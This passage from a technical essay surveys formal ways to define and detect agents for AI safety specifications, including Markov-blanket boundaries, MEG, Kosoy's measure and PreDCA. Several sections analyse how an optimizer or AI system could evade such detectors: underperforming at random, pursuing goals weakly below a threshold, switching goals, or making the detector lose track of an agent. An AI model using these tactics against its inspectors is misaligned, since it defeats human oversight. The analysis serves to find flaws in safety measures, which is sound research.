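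Software suits formal proof better than a quarry does, because a program is a set of symbols and rules. But people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit carefully. An optimizer that can't get a false proof past the checker could still exploit mistakes in the specs or assumptions. ARIA's named applications include secure software, grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. None of them obviously requires a definition of an agent, so success in these areas wouldn't show that anyone can write a definition that withstands optimization.

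## Boundaries and Markov blankets as marks of an agent

If davidad's specification defines agents by their boundaries, a verifier must be able to compute those boundaries. Most proposals define a boundary as whatever carries all the influence between an inside and an outside. A definition based on skin or cell membranes would be too narrow, because an ant colony as a whole has neither.

### The Markov blanket

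The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) defines the blanket of a variable as the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. For a whole system with interior V and environment E, a blanket B satisfies

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) · P(E | B).

In a causal graph without loops, the blanket of a variable normally consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. We can add a variable C, the location of the cheese, to the example of the mouse on the icy floor. The mouse's position X has one direct cause, its choice D, and one direct effect, the payoff U, which also depends on C. The blanket of X is therefore D, U and C. C belongs in the blanket, even though it doesn't influence where the mouse ends up, because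 it helps us infer X from U. If we know that the mouse got the cheese and that the cheese was on the right, we know that the mouse was on the right.

Every variable in such a graph has a blanket, so having one can't be enough to make something an agent. Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that even a single microscopic element has one at each instant. A rock's surface also separates its interior from the outside about as well as a mouse's skin does.

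### Critch's directed boundary

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a more demanding definition, which he summarized as an approximate directed Markov blanket. He wanted to define living systems, including some that hardly count as agents. He divides the complete state of the world at time t into four parts:

- The interior V_t, which he calls the viscera.
- The active boundary A_t, which the interior mainly controls, such as a mouse's muscles.
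- The passive boundary P_t, which the environment mainly controls, such as the light-sensitive cells in its eyes.
- The environment E_t, which is everything else.

In the ideal case, the environment affects the interior only through the passive boundary, and the interior affects the environment only through the active boundary. Real organisms fall short of this, so Critch measures the leakage. He uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the average number of bits that Y adds to what Z already reveals about X. Inward leakage (infiltration) and outward leakage (exfiltration) are then

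Infil = Agg_t I((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Exfil = Agg_t I((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}); V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t),

where Agg combines the values from all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

Suppose a gate near a burrow is open half the time, at random, and a radio implant in a mouse's brain responds to it. One bit of the mouse's interior at the next time step matches the gate 90% of the time, and the mouse's present interior, muscles and senses carry no information about the gate's position. Our uncertainty about the gate is 1 bit before we observe that interior bit and −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, afterward. Infiltration at that step is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the mouse hears the gate instead, the sound is part of P_t. Once we know P_t, the gate's position adds no information about the mouse's next state, so infiltration is zero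 however closely its brain tracks the gate.

Scott Garrabrant, who also studies the foundations of agency, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. For example, a mouse moves its whiskers, but grass also bends them. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side has more control over it, as measured by the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result.

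Critch also requires the boundary and interior to carry out a decision process that keeps the arrangement going. He models this process as a rule that takes V_t, A_t and P_t and gives probabilities for V_{t+1} and A_{t+1}. The rule does not take the environment as an input, so it can describe the organism perfectly only if infiltration is zero. It is unclear whether this requirement excludes a rock, because Critch leaves open which rules count as decisions. One could describe a rock as following the rule "stay as you are", which keeps its surface intact.

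### A minimal safety specification

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says he wants to formalize injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He regards this as a much smaller task than specifying everything people value. People can agree that nobody should be stabbed even if they disagree about what makes a life good. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his description of defending the boundaries of sentient beings as "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

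Davidad calls the underlying assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features they understand, such as violations of human boundaries, that can all feasibly be kept near zero, and that doing so would make it very likely that humanity survives. He agrees that boundaries alone would not be enough, and that a specification would need a short list of additions such as clean air and water.

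The mathematics is also incomplete. Critch's definition assumes a single clock for the whole world, which davidad calls "clearly inadequate"; he would rather use an ordering of which events can affect which others. Consent is another gap, because a system that strictly protected boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumor even if the patient had asked for the operation. Critch gives a simple case in which two single-celled organisms exchange DNA, and argues that neither violates the other's boundary if each opens its own by following its own decision rule. Davidad hopes for general "boundary protocols" that would cover the surgeon, but doesn't yet see how to define them mathematically.

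### Nutrients, viruses, cancer and persuasion

A cell takes in nutrients through channels in its membrane. These channels are part of its boundary, so feeding the cell involves no infiltration, as a designer would want.

Viruses are harder to classify. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats them as leakage, because they can influence people in ways that people can't control or prevent. But many viruses enter a cell by attaching to its surface and being taken in by the cell. By the information measure, such a virus resembles a nutrient. Critch's requirement of a lasting decision process might separate the two, since food keeps the process going and an infection can end it. That works only if the permitted rules are simple enough, because a flexible rule could include "if this particle attaches, copy it until the membrane bursts", and the infected cell would then be following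 its rule.

Cancer grows inside a person's boundary, so a system that only protects boundaries would not have to cure it, and treatment might itself count as a violation. Davidad accepts this and expects the specification to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer. A carcinogen in the water supply would be a different problem, because it would cross the boundary when people drank it.

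Speech reaches people through their eyes and ears, so neither a weather forecast nor a manipulative argument involves infiltration. Davidad has suggested defining the boundary within a simplified model of how people normally take in information, and counting something as a violation if it makes that model predict badly. Ordinary conversation would not violate the boundary, but an unprecedented stimulus that overwhelmed someone's judgment would. He concedes that this approach handles manipulation poorly, since familiar kinds of advertising fit the model and already do harm. One remedy he mentions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

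### Harm without leakage

An optimizer that has to keep infiltration at zero can still poison food, tell lies, or withdraw something that people depend on. At the quarry, for example, the system could divert the stream and wait for the mice to die of thirst. A commenter on the compilation imagines AI systems that take over the whole economy, wait until people no longer know how to run it, and then stop maintaining it, so that people starve although nothing has crossed their boundaries. A defender of boundaries replied that breaking a promise of support would be a kind of theft, but this adds a theory of promises to what was supposed to be a minimal specification.

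The rule forbids very different things depending on how someone describes the boundary. A falling rock, for example, has to pass through a mouse's skin before it reaches the heart. If P_t contains the full physical state of the skin and the time steps are short enough, P_t already includes the rock's arrival, and the environment adds no information. Infiltration is then close to zero for almost anything that can happen to a mouse. If P_t contains only signals from the sense organs, the same rock causes infiltration.

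Mutual information also measures only influences that vary. Suppose the implant copies the gate's position perfectly. Infiltration is then 1 bit if the gate is open half the time, about 0.08 bits if it is open 99% of the time, and zero if it is always open, although the implant still controls part of the mouse's brain. An optimizer could lower the score by making the harm certain. Some researchers would therefore define boundaries by interventions, comparing what happens to the mouse when someone opens or shuts the gate.

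The choice of Agg creates another weakness. If Agg averages over a million time steps, a fatal event that leaks 1 bit in a single step adds only a millionth of a bit to the average. Taking the maximum fixes this, but a brief, harmless leak then scores as high as a lasting one.

### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat argued that a Markov blanket can't enclose an agent that moves in response to its surroundings, and his colleague Abram Demski published the argument. Suppose each variable in a physical model records what is in a given square at a given moment. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right depending on where it smells cheese. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen without knowing which way the mouse will go. A blanket around the right-hand square contains the mouse only some of the time, while one around all three squares always contains the mouse but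 also contains the cheese.

A blanket could follow a mouse whose path was known in advance, but an agent's path generally depends on what happens around it. Observing the path afterward doesn't help either, because a blanket describes independence across every outcome the model allows. The modeler could add a variable that represents the mouse wherever it is, but would then have found the agent without using a blanket.

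John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, replied that the argument applies only to "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a causal graph in two. Any random variables that produce the required independence can form a blanket. One of them could be the temperature of the mouse's skin, wherever the skin is. We can know that temperature without knowing the mouse's location.

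Demski then withdrew the general claim, acknowledging that he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. He had also pointed out that dropping this assumption might create a problem for Critch, who needs causal arrows into and out of the boundary to distinguish perception from action. A variable constructed separately from the causal graph may not have those arrows. Another commenter suggested building a higher-level causal model whose variables summarize the physical ones, so that interventions on one model correspond to interventions on the other.

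Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, instead of using fixed boundary variables. A mouse going left and the same mouse going right would be two different patterns, and each could count as an entity.

Wentworth's reply shows that a Markov blanket can exist around a moving animal, but he agreed that the simplest version lacks an account of where the agent is. A detector has to infer the agent's location from raw data, so an optimizer can hide the mouse by making the detector lose track of the skin, without changing the mouse's boundary.

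### How often blankets exist

Much of the interest in blankets comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Friston argues that blankets arise wherever parts of a system affect only their near neighbors, and that, under further conditions, an observer can interpret the inside of a blanket as making inferences about the outside. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses blankets to argue that a mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects outside the individual.

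In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. Pearl's is a pattern of independence in a probability distribution, whereas Friston's also restricts how influence flows through a physical system. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the physical boundary as an interpretation of the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues also argued that the formalism doesn't pick out a single principled boundary between an agent and its environment. One commentator replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agency to. Leaving the boundary open may be acceptable in biology, but a safety rule has to specify which boundary counts. A rule that protects only the boundary of an ant colony, for example, may permit killing an ant inside it.

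Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied weakly coupled linear systems with random noise and found that even there, blankets are not typical and appear only when the connections between parts are sparse. Dalton Sakthivadivel has argued that approximate blankets are common in large systems with sparse connections. The two results are compatible, so whether real organisms have blankets depends largely on how sparse their connections are.

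Part of the difficulty is that a boundary's present state doesn't record its past. Suppose a twig snaps at the entrance of a burrow, and both the mouse inside and an owl outside become alert. A moment later the entrance is quiet, but the mouse and the owl are still alert. Their states are correlated because of the snap, which is part of the entrance's history but leaves no trace in its present state. For this reason, Beck and Ramstead define blankets over whole histories, and point out that a system with the right causal structure often has no blanket in its long-run distribution of states. Critch's definition also avoids the problem, because it measures only how much the environment improves the prediction of the next step.

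*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the condition on momentary states. The Gray-Scott model simulates two chemicals that react and spread out. With suitable settings, it produces spots that grow, divide, compete for material and die. Pearson compared the average concentration of one chemical in each spot's core with the average in a ring just outside, using about 96,000 observations of spots from one long run. The candidate blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge.

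The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Once the flow was known, this rose to 0.130 nats, whereas it would have fallen to zero if the flow were a blanket. Pearson attributes the rise to the flow's dependence on the difference between the concentrations on either side. If we know that the difference is 3, learning that the inside is at 10 tells us that the outside is at 7. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow, the shared information fell by about a fifth, from 0.075 to 0.061 nats.

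A band of surrounding material about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside from everything farther out. As Pearson notes, any field with short-range effects would show this, so it isn't evidence that the spots infer anything. The test covers one chemical model and a few boundaries, and others might work better. But the boundaries he tried gave very different results for the same spots, so an optimizer that could influence the choice of boundary could influence the result.

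### Finding blankets in data

A detector also has to find blankets that nobody has marked. The number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of parts, and finding the right one is computationally hard in general. Beck and Ramstead add a preference for simplicity to choose among the possible blankets. Their algorithm labels each observed element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment, and the labels can change over time as long as no element passes directly between object and environment. It alternates between updating the labels and fitting a simple model of how the object, boundary and environment evolve. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the best-scoring run.

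The new algorithm's first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. A method based on fixed blankets always identified the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm most often labeled whichever balls were moving as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment. Its next most common solution treated the still balls as a boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, but they label different balls as the object.

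The algorithm also tracked a flame along a burning fuse, even though the material in a flame keeps changing. Some runs labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but these scored worse. In a simulation of particles that form something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five. Two were earlier and later forms of the membrane, and two were earlier and later forms of the nucleus.

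Beck and Ramstead set out to find objects in general, so their algorithm is right to pick out flames and swinging balls, but an agent detector would need a further test. They also warn that the algorithm's linear approximations make it unreliable for prediction. An optimizer could exploit the algorithm's preference for simplicity, because that preference applies to the whole scene. If the quarry system could make the mice move in step with its machines, the simplest description might treat both as one object.

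Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, aims at agents directly. His program looks for them in unlabeled data and works as follows:

1. Keep the variables that show enough activity.
2. Group them into N clusters according to how much information they share.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount ε of leftover mutual information.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and repeat from the second step.
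5. Classify the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal.

Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. When controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into a single agent. It also merged controllers that behaved identically, so separate solar panels that respond to sunlight in the same way count as one agent. It often misclassified variables that rarely changed unless it had a lot of data. Zarncke adds that overlooking a common cause can put the boundaries in the wrong places, and that the program can't yet find agents in real-world data.

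An optimizer could easily exploit these errors. The first step might exclude a hibernating dormouse because so little about it changes, and sedating a mouse could have the same effect. Identical clockwork mice would count as one agent, but if a rule required a minimum number of agents, an optimizer could make each mouse run a little differently so that they counted separately. The solar panels pass the blanket test without having anything most people would call a goal. Zarncke proposes inferring a cluster's goals from its inputs and outputs once the program has found it, but he hasn't implemented this step.

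## Goal-directedness as compression or prediction

A detector that starts from boundaries still needs a way to tell whether a system has a goal. Most proposals build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer can predict a falling stone from physics (the physical stance) or predict a game-playing computer by assuming that it wants to win (the intentional stance). Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Formal versions compare a direct description of a system's behavior with the description "it optimizes U", where U is a utility function that gives each outcome a value. The system is an agent to the extent that the second description is shorter or predicts the behavior better.

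Suppose a mouse is in a maze with 1,000 junctions and can make one of four moves at each. A table that lists its move at every junction takes 2,000 bits. If the observer already has a map and a method for finding routes, "it takes the shortest route to the cheese" takes only the 10 bits needed to locate the cheese. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most such tables can't be compressed, so a policy with a short description is unusual. But a mouse that always turns left has a short description too, so the goal-based description has to be shorter than the best mechanical description as well as the table.

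### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues, who discussed the thermostat as a borderline case, express the comparison as a probability. The observer sees a system's inputs x and outputs y. One model, M_d, mixes many possible devices, each of which maps the history so far directly to an output. The other, M_g, mixes many possible agents, each of which has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, but errs with some probability ε. If both models start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

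P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

A system can score highly for goal-directedness without planning. The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, can play strongly by reacting to the board without searching ahead. It still scores well because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of weights needed to describe its mechanism.

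Orseau and colleagues tested the formula in a grid world with four colored balloons as the candidate goals. Their devices choose each move using only the previous move and whatever is directly in front. Suppose a mouse makes ten moves, each the only best move toward the same balloon. M_g gives this sequence a probability of about 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 after averaging over all values of ε. If the mouse runs down a straight corridor, it is in the same situation ten times, and the device model M_d soon learns the pattern. M_d gives the sequence a probability of 1/286, so the formula gives an 87% probability that the mouse is an agent. If the route winds so much that every move is made in a new situation, M_d gives the sequence a probability of only 1/4¹⁰, and the odds in favor of an agent are nearly 24,000 to 1.

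The mouse has the same goal and the same skill in both cases. A system trying to evade detection could therefore lower its score by putting up fences that leave the mouse only straight runs. This is easy to do, and an inspector who watched only the mouse would see nothing wrong.

In the published tests, the detector favored "agent" over "device" by about 940 to 1 for a system that went straight to a balloon, and it classified one that ran in circles as a device. It still classified a system as an agent when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. It gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device, although neither model predicted the movement well. When a system headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the device model predicted it better than an agent model with a single fixed goal, but an agent model that allowed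 occasional changes of goal did far better than both. If a detector's agent model leaves out such changes, an optimizer can evade the detector by making the system switch goals partway.

### Preferences in a cellular automaton

Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does without this assumption. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state in discrete steps by a fixed rule. Any finite set of cells, together with their current states, is a structure that might have preferences. For a structure s that exists at step i, he writes

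P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) · P(u) / P(s at i).

The prior P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximize u would have put s at i.

This formula discounts goals that almost any structure would serve. Suppose a patch of grid can hold a million different structures. All of them let entropy rise, but only a thousand reliably bring cheese to a burrow. Someone who wanted cheese would pick any particular one of those thousand with probability 1/1,000, while someone who wanted entropy to rise would pick it with probability 1/1,000,000. If the two goals are equally simple, finding such a structure favors the cheese goal by 1,000 to 1.

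Oesterheld assigns each structure a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a yes-or-no verdict on whether it has preferences. The welfare of structure s at step i is the sum over all utility functions u of P(u | s at i) · u(h), where h is the entire history of the world. Total welfare is the sum of this quantity over all structures and steps. For structures without real preferences, he expects most of the probability to fall on constant utility functions, which give every history the same value and so can't affect a decision.

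He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. An optimizer instructed to raise total welfare would have reason to spoof the measure by finding the smallest pattern with an easily satisfied preference and filling the grid with copies of it. The definition of a structure makes this problem worse because every subset of an object's cells counts as one, so an object of 20 cells contains more than a million overlapping structures.

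The imagined chooser creates another way to spoof the definition. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure", since nothing physical corresponds to the structure's true intentions. A plug that a plumber cut to fit a pipe would then have the goal of blocking the pipe. The definition can therefore assign a high probability to a well-made tool having a purpose that only its maker has.

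### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better "this system pursues U" predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. To get predictions from U without assuming that the system is perfect, they consider every level of success a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. The score of a policy π is

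MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ],

where π′ ranges over these maximally random policies, D over the system's decisions, Pa_D is whatever the decision responds to, and |D| is the number of options. For a single decision, π′ chooses option d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). The number β sets how strongly the policy favors better options.

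In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each with probability one half, and moves left or right. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 80%, which requires β = ln 2, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats.

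At 60%, the average log probability is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67, and the score falls to about 0.02. This mouse gets a quarter less cheese than the mouse at 80% and scores about 90% lower, but it still beats chance. Near chance, the score is roughly 2(p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of moving toward the cheese, so halving the advantage over chance cuts the score to a quarter. An AI system kept below 0.05 nats per decision could still choose correctly 65% of the time.

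MEG adds up over decisions, which limits this kind of evasion. Thirty-five independent decisions at 60% give about as much evidence as one at 100%. An inspector who sets the threshold on the total can catch a system that pursues its goal weakly but persistently, if they see enough of its decisions.

A mouse that moves toward the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, and one that always runs away scores 0.69. A policy that minimizes U scores as high as one that maximizes it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the minimizer a negative score instead. The unsigned version is useful for an agent detector because an AI system that deliberately fails a test every time still gets the maximum score, and would have to fail at random to look like a mere device.

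Two other properties remove possible weaknesses. Multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score, whereas an older method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted would rate the same mouse as more goal-directed toward 2U than toward U. A system also always scores zero for a utility function that its decisions can't influence.

If nobody knows the goal, the score is the highest MEG for any utility function in a chosen set, such as all functions of certain target variables. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system influences next week's state only through tomorrow's, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An AI system with a long-term plan therefore can't avoid detection simply because its goal is far in the future, as long as the inspector measures the right intermediate variables.

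They tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without letting the wind push it off a cliff. As they made its policy more random, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, success became weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal, so the score for that goal fell even though the policy remained optimal. The score over all utility functions in the set stayed higher, because the agent still went straight to the nearest goal squares. An optimizer might similarly scatter cheese over a field so that the mouse succeeds wherever it goes. A detector that tested only whether the mouse wants cheese would lose its evidence, while one that also tested whether it wants the nearest cheese would keep much of it.

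### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical foundations for AI alignment, measures how rarely a random policy would do as well as the one observed. For a program G and a utility function U,

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy achieves at least as much U as G does].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program, g is 10 bits. The program's agency score is g minus K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal U. If U takes 4 bits to describe, the score is 6. If U takes 15 bits, the score is −5, and the program's good result is no evidence that it pursues U.

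Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right ten times, and random policies make each choice by a fair coin flip. The table compares g, before subtracting K(U), with the total MEG estimated from the same record, converted to bits.

| Choices toward the cheese | Total MEG (bits) | g (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

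Underperforming lowers both scores, though g falls more slowly. The scores differ most for the mouse that always runs away, since every random policy gets at least as much cheese as it does. Under Kosoy's measure, this mouse would still count as an agent, but with the goal of avoiding cheese, which takes about as many bits to state as the goal of getting it.

### Finding whoever caused the AI to exist

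Kosoy uses the measure in PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Here the detector decides whose goals an AI should serve, rather than where it may dig. The AI would do the following:

1. Form hypotheses about the whole universe and work out which programs are running in each.
2. Find the agents among those programs that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. These are its precursors.
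3. Pick out the human precursors, and discard any hypothesis that contains a suspicious one.
4. Infer the human precursors' utility functions and pursue some combination of them.

The first step relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A standard learning agent describes the world from its own point of view, so it needs "bridge rules" to translate physics into what its camera shows. These rules make its hypotheses much more complicated and distort its reasoning. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because that event is simple to describe in terms of pixels.

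A physicalist agent instead describes the universe from outside and searches it for places where its own source code is running. The agent expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. To decide whether a program is running, it checks whether the world would look different if the program had given a different output. An agent inside the universe can't hold a complete model of it, so Kosoy replaces the usual single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent chooses the plan with the best worst case across that set.

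The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor, and so is a mouse that could have chewed through the power cable. PreDCA would classify the mouse as irrelevant, so it would protect field mice only as far as people want them protected. Because the AI infers people's goals as they were before it existed, it gains nothing by changing what people want afterward. This removes a form of optimization pressure that affects any system that takes its goals from its users' current approval.

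Simulated worlds are a more serious worry. A powerful being in another universe might simulate the AI's surroundings. An AI that favors simple hypotheses could find it simpler to locate itself in a world built around it than in ours. It would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation, treat the being running it as a precursor, and perhaps adopt that being's goals. This could happen even if the being doesn't exist, as long as the AI gives the hypothesis enough weight. The spoofing takes place within the AI's own beliefs and doesn't require anyone to alter the physical world.

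Physicalism helps, because a hypothesis no longer gains from having short bridge rules. PreDCA also discards hypotheses with precursors that are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AI systems. But this needs a classifier that recognizes humans among unfamiliar programs, and Kosoy acknowledged that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough one. She later suggested that the filter might be unnecessary, because an AI and a user who can each see what the other sees should converge on the same beliefs. No one has proved this, and a proof might have to assume that the AI and the user already have similar goals.

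Kosoy's theory requires that running more computations never makes the world worse, and she considers this requirement the strongest objection to physicalism. An AI built on the theory couldn't represent someone's wish that a suffering mind had never existed. If people do have such wishes, the AI would infer the wrong utility functions even after identifying the right people.

### Rocks that happen to fit

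A rock that blocks a pipe by chance can score high on any of these measures if the observer treats its size as a choice. If only one of 1,000 possible sizes fits, g is about 10 bits. Defenders can reply that "block this particular pipe" also takes bits to state, so a single lucky fit shouldn't leave a high net score. They can also widen the pipe and see whether the rock adapts, as causal definitions do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

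The reply about description length works for accidental fits because they are rare, but it works less well when an optimizer can search for them. If an optimizer picks the best-fitting rock out of a million, only about one rock in a million would fit that well by chance. The rock therefore scores about 20 bits, even though the optimizer did all the selecting. Similarly, a clockwork mouse that replays a recorded route to the cheese would pass as an agent until someone moved the cheese. Behavioral scores can therefore be spoofed whenever the inspector only watches and the optimizer controls what the inspector sees.

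### Choices too small to compress

A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of evidence. If a goal takes 10 bits to state, even a perfect agent has to make ten such choices before the goal gives the shorter description of its behavior. A hibernating dormouse, for example, makes almost no choices. An optimizer can also evade detection by confining a mouse to a narrow pipe, where it can only go forward or back.

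An inspector can get more evidence by recording behavior in finer detail. A movement with 16 possible combinations of speed and direction can carry up to 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues stress that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't establish a lack of goal-directedness. A detector could therefore return "too little evidence" for the confined mouse instead of "no agent". The digging rule would then have to cover that case, and the quarry system would try to get whichever answer lets it dig.

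### Utility functions that fit anything

For any behavior, there is a utility function that rewards only that behavior. Under MEG, every deterministic policy is therefore maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the set of utility functions is flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. They avoid the problem by choosing target variables that exclude the system's actions, but this can fail if a target variable records the actions indirectly. For example, a clockwork mouse on wet ground leaves tracks that are as predictable as its moves.

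The other remedy is to subtract the utility function's complexity from the score, as Kosoy does, but whether this works depends on how she draws the random policies. Suppose a clockwork mouse runs a 1,000-bit program that makes 10,000 choices between left and right. The utility function "do exactly what this program does" takes about 1,000 bits to state. If the random policies choose by coin flip, only one in 2^10,000 would do as well as the mouse, so the mouse gets a net score of about 9,000 bits. Any deterministic mechanism that runs for long enough can pass in this way.

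Drawing shorter programs more often prevents this. A program of L bits is then drawn with probability at least roughly 2^−L, so g can't be much greater than L. The toy's g falls to about 1,000 bits at most, and subtracting the bits needed to describe the utility function cancels it. But the same correction lowers the score of any real agent that follows a simple rule. If "turn toward the smell of cheese" is about as short as "get cheese", the mouse scores near zero. The fix for spoofing makes evasion easier, since an agent can avoid detection by pursuing its goal with a rule no longer than the goal. Agents with complicated goals that take great skill to achieve are easier to distinguish from mechanisms, provided the skill takes many more bits to describe than the goal.

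### Description lengths that nobody can compute

An algorithm can't find the shortest description of every behavior, because it can't always tell whether a shorter program would eventually produce the same output or run forever. The prior in Oesterheld's formula has this problem, and the formula also needs a theory of rational choice that philosophers still dispute. He therefore presents the formula as a first step and doesn't claim that anyone could apply it.

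Orseau and colleagues' approach has a problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. If devices include all possible programs, one of them is an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out the best action. Any agent can then also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 10 bits in the chosen programming language, the evidence for an agent over a device can never exceed about 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches.

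Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior, which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. This heavily penalizes the interpreter, but their agents' planning computation still goes unpenalized, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of the utility function twice, which lowers the prior probability of a 20-bit goal by another factor of about a million. They offer this as one possible correction, and a different one could change whether a borderline system such as a thermostat counts as an agent.

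In practice, an inspector can only use the shortest descriptions found so far, and an optimizer can exploit whatever the search misses. If the inspector overlooks a simple mechanism inside a complicated-looking toy, the direct description seems too long and the toy passes as an agent. A real agent can also pass as a device if the inspector overlooks its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm can miss a goal this way when it represents possible goals with a neural network, because its search may stop at a goal that isn't the best fit. Its score is then only a lower bound, so a low value can mean that the system has no goal or that the search didn't find it.

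## Discovering agents by causal experiment

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An observer who only watches a clockwork mouse replay a recorded route can't tell whether it meets this definition, because they never see what it would do if the cheese were somewhere else. A system with only two options can meet the definition, although its behavior is too simple to compress. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't, because it can't adapt.

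### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph leaves out the rules that connect its variables. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a partner, called its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. For the mouse on the icy floor, the graph D → X → U gains three mechanisms:

- D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.
- X̃ is the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, which is 0.75.
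- Ũ is the probability that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9.

Mechanisms can influence each other. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that the mouse would follow a different rule if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

Suppose the mouse runs the course hundreds of times and learns only between runs. If an experimenter changes the cheese's usual place for every run, this changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it. Lifting the mouse onto the right-hand square in a single run changes X without changing any mechanism, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then records many runs.

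One reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary objected that people and other agents that plan can change their policy after a single surprising event. Such an agent may adapt during a run, which makes it harder to distinguish changing a variable from changing its mechanism.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse has a reason to respond to the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use "terminal edges" to separate goals from means. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

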